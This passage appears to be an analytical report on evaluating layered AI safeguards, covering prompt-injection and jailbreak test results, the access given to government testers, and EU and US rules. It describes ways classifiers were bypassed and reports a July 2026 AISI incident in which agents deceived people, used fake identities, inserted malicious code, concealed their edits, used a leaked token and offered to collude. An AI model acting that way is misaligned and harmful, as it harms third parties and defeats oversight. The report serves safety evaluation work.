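An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters, but they gave much less protection against repeated attempts. This attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 36 with them. In the computer-use test, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded without probes, so probes could hardly lower the success rate further.

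The browser test used 110 simulated environments with ten attempts in each. In the protected version, Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so the fall from 2.64% to zero can't be credited to either layer alone. The 2.64% baseline is also artificial, because Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs the probes.

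Zero successes in 1,100 attempts would rule out a true success rate above about 0.3% if the attempts were independent, but only a rate above about 2.7% if each of the 110 environments counts as one trial. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attackers who adapted to auto mode might succeed more often.

In the coding tests, attacks succeeded only when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled the request. The earlier attacker succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. The stronger attacker also succeeded in some requests that Opus 4.8 handled, but in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 handled. A filter intended to stop misuse by customers may therefore have made customers more vulnerable to attacks by other people.

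These figures compare the two models on different requests, because the filters sent those that looked like cyberattacks to Opus 4.8. Those requests may also have contained the most effective injections. The earlier attacker had also trained against older Claude models, which may have made its attacks better suited to Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have to send the same attacks to Fable 5.1 with the cybersecurity filter off to measure the effect of fallback.

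The browser test results are consistent with this. The system fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, but those attempts included 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About 17% of attempts with fallback succeeded, compared with about 1% of attempts that used only Fable 5.1.

A separate benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan, showed no such difference. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with fallback and 4 of 5,471 without it. Anthropic concludes that fallback does not reduce robustness on this benchmark. But with so few successes, the true rates could still differ severalfold.

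### Fallback and the model's behaviour

Anthropic also tested whether fallback changes the product's behaviour more generally. In about 720 simulated scenarios, one AI model tried to draw out harmful or deceptive behaviour from Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, and another scored the conversations. Both products had filters, but they were arranged differently.

| | Cybersecurity filters | What happens after a block |
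|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | Another model may continue |
| Mythos 5.1 | Off | No other model takes over |

Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 on overall misaligned behaviour. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models, which sometimes answered requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. It adds that these older models are less capable, so their answers would be less useful to someone planning harm. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on forbidden cyberattacks, and Anthropic attributes this to the missing filters.

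Both explanations are plausible, but the test can't separate them because the two products differ in two ways. Anthropic could isolate the effect of fallback by retesting Fable 5.1 with all its filters on and fallback to other models disabled. It could then turn off the cybersecurity filters to measure their effect.

### What the GPT-6 Astra figures describe

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra under one name, but users encounter different configurations. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and classifiers monitor how people use it, in some cases by examining its internal activity. OpenAI also looks for misuse after conversations end. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers for unauthorised actions, and that it trained the model itself to refuse more strictly for high-risk accounts. The rules for an account can therefore change how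 the model responds without an external filter blocking the request.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures measure the models' trained refusals, without the production filters. They suggest Astra depends less on those filters than Sol did, which matters to ordinary users if a filter fails. They don't show how often an attack would succeed in ChatGPT, or how often Astra would refuse a network administrator's legitimate question. OpenAI expected its launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants.

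The gap between 59% and 91.5% may also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expects those earlier models to score lower. If the cybersecurity figures come from the same kind of prompts, Sol was at a disadvantage, and new attacks aimed at Astra might narrow the gap. However, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the test.

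The exploit results describe what Astra can do for approved security workers who have access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it also built a test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra performed much better than Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. Ordinary users can get an idea from these results of how much the filters have to hold back, but not of how much help their own accounts would provide.

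Anthropic also used ExploitBench, and Mythos 5.1 produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs with its safeguards off. This result should not be compared directly with Astra's 100%, because the companies report different measures and tested under different access conditions. Anthropic warns that its results may not be comparable with public rankings of products as sold.

A customer's access tier can determine which model they use as well as which filters apply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further for specialised security work. It refuses fewer high-risk requests than Sol and is available through a separate tier, Daybreak Red. A published result for "GPT-5.6" could therefore come from different weights than the ones a customer uses.

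OpenAI's test of out-of-scope attacks is the easiest of the three to misread. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI had told the models to develop exploits and ran the safeguards in observation-only mode. The 56% is a serious warning about Sol under those conditions. It doesn't mean that half of ordinary users' tasks would lead to a break-in, because most users never ask for an exploit and the production safeguards could have stopped some of the attempts.

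Astra had no observed failures, which is encouraging because no filter was blocking its actions, so the restraint came from the model. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a model may behave better because it recognises a test. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a statement that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

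### What to record with each result

These examples suggest the minimum information to record for each cell of a configuration matrix. The last column shows how much of that information Anthropic supplied for Fable 5.1's 9.26% result in the coding test.

| Item | Why readers need it | Record for the 9.26% |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Another version, or a fallback model, may have produced the answers | Final Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 handling 95% of requests |
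| System prompt | It can change the results without any change to the weights | Not stated with the result |
| Filter versions and thresholds | They determine which requests the system blocks or diverts | Cybersecurity and biology filters on, probes off, no versions or thresholds |
| Access tier | Approved customers may have weaker filters or a different model | General access |
| Surface (the app, tool or API) | Flagged requests may lead to a refusal or to another model's answer | Coding environments, apparently through the API |
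| Date | The provider may have changed any of the above | Published 1 September 2026, no test date |

Developers have a reason to keep exact thresholds private, since attackers could use them. But developers could still give each combination of filters and thresholds a version number, so that readers know when the combination has changed.

The record should also include the model's settings. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering, because the API's default had changed and the testers had not set the option. The same details should be recorded for comparison scores. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released. It also corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests because of a configuration error.

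Fable 5's strict GPQA score of 56% illustrates how outdated a result can become after a filter update. If the filters diverted 42% of the questions in June, as estimated above, and an update cut this by 85%, the reduction Anthropic reported for biology requests in August, only about 6% of the questions would still be diverted. If Fable 5 still answered 95% of the rest correctly, its strict score would rise to about 89%.

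The fallback model can change as well. In June, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, and by September they went to Opus 5. A June score that included fallback answers would be out of date even if the filters still flagged the same requests. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* told API customers to name a fallback model in each request. Customers can now let Anthropic choose one for each category, so the configuration can change even if their code doesn't.

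A filter update makes only part of the matrix obsolete. In the invented three-layer system, a new input filter would invalidate the four cells that include an input filter and leave the other four intact. Testers would need to measure those four again before calculating what each layer adds. If they subtracted an old cell from a new one, they might credit another layer with a change that came from the new filter.

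Sometimes a provider changes its policy along with its filter, and the test questions then need new labels. Fable 5.1 allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters blocked more often. A team that reused an old test set with those searches marked as harmful would count permitted answers as failures.

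## Access to stripped-down configurations and the risks of running them

Most people outside an AI company can test only a few of the possible configurations, because developers that keep their weights private rarely share helpful-only models or let customers turn off filters. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have much wider access under voluntary agreements. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing with some safeguards off began to target real people and organisations.

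### What an outsider can measure

| Configuration | Ordinary outsider | Government tester with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer's finished product | Yes, under the normal account rules | Yes, sometimes with account bans off |
| Same model through the API, with the tester's own system prompt | Yes, usually with the provider's filters on | Yes |
| Same model with its external filters off | Rarely | Sometimes |
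| Closed developer's filters alone | No | Partly, through classifier scores |
| Closed developer's helpful-only model | No | Sometimes |
| Open-weight model, with any filters or training the tester adds | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders can study individual layers freely in open-weight models. In October 2026, for example, AISI reported that filtering pretraining data was an effective and selective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

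Outsiders can learn much less about the layers of a closed product. Even when an API marks what a filter blocked, customers can't tell how much the filter contributes. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests. The input filter blocks 600, the model refuses 380, and 20 get harmful answers. Without the filter, the harmful-output rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the model would have refused all 600 blocked requests, to 62%, if it would have given harmful answers to all of them. Only the developer, or someone with special access, can find out the true rate.

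Account rules can also change the product during a test. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, signs of cyber misuse may lead to a suspension or a stricter blocking configuration. A researcher who sends hundreds of hacking requests might therefore face stricter safeguards by the end of the test.

Outsiders therefore have to trust the developer on many claims about individual layers. They can't check how often GPT-6 Astra refuses jailbreaks without its production filters, how many attacks Anthropic's classifiers stop on a fixed model, or whether a helpful-only version is as capable as the released one. They also can't check how a released version differs from the one that was tested. After AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, OpenAI said AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter cybersecurity safeguards, according to TRT Haber's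 *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Customers can see whether the public version refuses a particular request, but they can't compare it with the version AISI tested.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two bodies tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them several kinds of access, each with a different use.

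| What testers received | What they could do with it |
|---|---|
| Safeguard prototypes before release | Find weaknesses before customers depended on the safeguards |
| Versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded | Develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to each stronger defence |
| Helpful-only versions | Measure capability and score more precisely how harmful an answer was |
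| Design documents, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules | Concentrate on the parts most likely to fail |
| Classifier scores in real time | See which changes to an attack brought it closer to success |

With this access, the testers found that an attacker could bypass early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to avoid detection. In response, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that one attack.

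Testers can adapt each attack to the stronger versions, so a low success rate on the full system is better evidence that the defences work than a low rate from reused attacks. But access to the scores gives testers an advantage over most real attackers, who see only whether they get an answer. Testers are therefore likely to find a jailbreak sooner than equally skilled outsiders would.

OpenAI gave AISI similar access for its work on biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), this access included helpful-only models, prototype safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off some mitigations so that AISI could test parts of the system separately, and built custom configurations in response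 to AISI's results. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes, changes to policy enforcement and further classifier training.

Some of the flaws were in the connections between layers. AISI found ways to get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Tests of the classifier alone would have missed these flaws, because the content never reached it.

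CAISI similarly found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and log in to websites for its user. The vulnerabilities at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. But by combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

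OpenAI also switched off account bans for AISI, but its moderation system kept flagging suspicious activity. By the end of the most intensive period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak and triggered many flags while doing so. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. That is plausible for someone using one account, but the test doesn't show how well bans would stop a group that spreads its attempts over many accounts.

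Both government bodies have briefly confirmed the collaborations. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* states that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits its research with concrete security improvements. Both bodies refer readers to the companies for details, so most of the public account comes from the companies that built the safeguards. The testers could compare configurations, but neither company's account gives harmful-output rates for the different versions, so readers can't calculate what each layer contributed.

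### The GPT-5.5 fix that AISI couldn't verify

The GPT-5.5 tests show that even a government tester with special access may be unable to check the configuration that matters most. For tests of hacking skill, OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI one version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. When the first refused, CAISI's experts continued with the second. This is a sensible way to estimate what the model can do, but the result doesn't describe either configuration alone.

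AISI tested the safeguards separately. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent to AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

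The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the updates. The same experts might have needed 60 hours to break the updated safeguards, or they might have adapted their attack in 20 minutes. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external testing campaigns. That is useful evidence, but in the card OpenAI lists those campaigns separately from AISI's work and doesn't say whether they included AISI's jailbreak.

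A simple check might have caught the problem earlier. The developer could send each test configuration with a version number and a few prompts with their expected results. If the tester's copy blocked different prompts from the launch version, both sides would know before the experts started work. AISI could also have tested the released product from an ordinary account, but it would have faced bans and been unable to switch off individual layers.

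### AISI's July 2026 incident

A model without its filters can be dangerous to run even if nobody intends to misuse it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking exercise acted against targets on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the exercise compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capability, and had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

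In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who reviewed the project's changes, but the volunteer refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same exercise.

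GPT-5.6 Sol took more limited actions. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model registered accounts with outside providers and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup didn't work.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. No system was monitoring the exercise for this kind of behaviour in real time.

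Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but that is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

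The companies emphasised that the conditions were unusual. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that Anthropic considered them deliberately permissive and not representative of any of its production models. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI accepts that its design choices contributed, but stresses that nobody told the agents to deceive anyone.

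### Why the same test with classifiers on would answer a different question

AISI wanted to know how well the models could attack a network. With the cyber classifiers on, the exercise would have measured whether the safeguards stopped the attack. If a classifier had blocked the first hacking command, the attack would have ended there, and AISI would have learned almost nothing about the model's skill.

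Such a run would also have been poor evidence about the model's restraint. If the agent never got far enough to need a fake identity, the run would not show whether it would create one. An absence of unsanctioned actions could mean either that the model respects limits or that the classifier ended the exercise early.

Turning off the classifiers and opening the internet were separate decisions, and AISI could have made one without the other.

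| | Internet open | Internet restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off | Skill and restraint when the agent can reach real targets | Skill inside the range, with little risk to outsiders |
| Classifiers on | Whether the safeguards stop harm in realistic conditions | Whether the safeguards stop hacking inside the range |

The July exercise covered only the first cell, so it can't show how much each decision contributed to the incident. If the developers ran their classifiers over the 122 existing transcripts, AISI could learn whether the classifiers would have flagged anything before the first unsanctioned action in each run, but not what the agent would have done after a block.

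### New precautions for outside tests

After the incident, AISI said it would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges and allow internet access only when someone had justified it. It also planned to monitor evaluations as they ran, so that it could flag or block actions outside the permitted scope, and to add checks that each task could be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had recently made and the work that remained.

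Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after reporting three earlier incidents in July. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company allowed the tests to resume on 31 August. By then Anthropic had built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026), outside testers must now use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and check whether tasks are possible. Before the tests begin, they must also have the model look for flaws in the test environment under close human supervision.

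A mistake in a test environment can let models reach real systems even when nobody meant to give them internet access. OpenAI describes a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests its models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access.

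These precautions change the configuration and therefore the results. An agent that can't download tools may score lower than a human attacker's agent would. If a monitor ends a run, testers need to record that separately, because counting it as a failed attack would make the model look less capable. The monitor also has to distinguish attacks on the simulated target, which the test is meant to elicit, from attacks on the sandbox.

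AISI still tests models with their safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI cautioned that the network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results are strong evidence of a large skill gap between the Astra models and Sol, but not of what customers could do with the safeguards on.

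### What the law requires

The EU has gone further than voluntary agreements by setting out when outsiders should have access to less protected models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets its legal obligations.

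The Code was still a draft when Bowen and colleagues called for testing before and after mitigations. The Decoder quotes the first draft as requiring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the EU's AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, notes that the final version kept a requirement for independent external evaluation, despite earlier discussions about removing it. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

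The final Code also says that, after release, companies should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The exception for similarly safe models applies too. Companies can provide access through an API, so evaluators don't need a copy of the weights.

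In its report to the AI Office on each model, a company should compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's capabilities. This is close to what Bowen and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't require testing each layer. A company could compare a helpful-only model with the finished product and never measure what the output filter adds. The public might not see the comparison, because companies only have to publish summaries of these reports.

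US law requires less. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) described a California bill that would make AI developers disclose their safety testing practices, and the governor signed it in September 2025. The law requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but not to give them a model with fewer safeguards or let them switch off a filter. A developer could therefore comply even if no outsider had tested an individual layer.

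At the federal level, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration was also considering mandatory government reviews of all new models, after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly. It was unclear what standards CAISI would use. Mandatory reviews would settle the question of access to individual layers only if the rules specified which configurations developers had to supply.

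### How far access should extend

The main reason to give more people access is that they could check claims that now depend on the developer's word. Outsiders also find problems that developers have missed, as CAISI did in ChatGPT Agent. Companies currently decide who gets access and can withdraw it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and several other countries have similar institutes, but those institutes had to rely on British and American findings. If AISI had made a mistake with that model, few others could have discovered it.

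Security is the main argument for keeping access narrow. Each additional tester is another organisation from which someone could steal a helpful-only model or the credentials for using it. Classifier scores and lists of known vulnerabilities would help attackers as much as they help testers. The July incident illustrates another risk, that the model itself will do damage during a test, even at an institute with experienced security staff. Developers also have legitimate commercial reasons to keep their designs confidential, although confidentiality protects them from embarrassing results as well.

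Some of this disagreement is about how to provide access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) looked for secure ways to provide it, drawing on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. The project was supported by Google, which has an interest in the outcome as a developer.

The danger depends heavily on what testers need to do. They can run an output filter on saved harmful answers without an agent or an internet connection. Testers who measure a helpful-only model's knowledge of biology can use it through an API while the developer keeps the weights. Tests of autonomous hacking need much stronger containment, so it is reasonable to limit them to fewer organisations. The same limits would be harder to justify for testing a filter on stored text.

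Confidentiality is also a weaker reason to withhold results than to withhold designs. A developer could publish the harmful-output rate for each configuration and ask an institute such as AISI to confirm the figures. An attacker might learn from these figures which layer is weakest, but not how to get past it.
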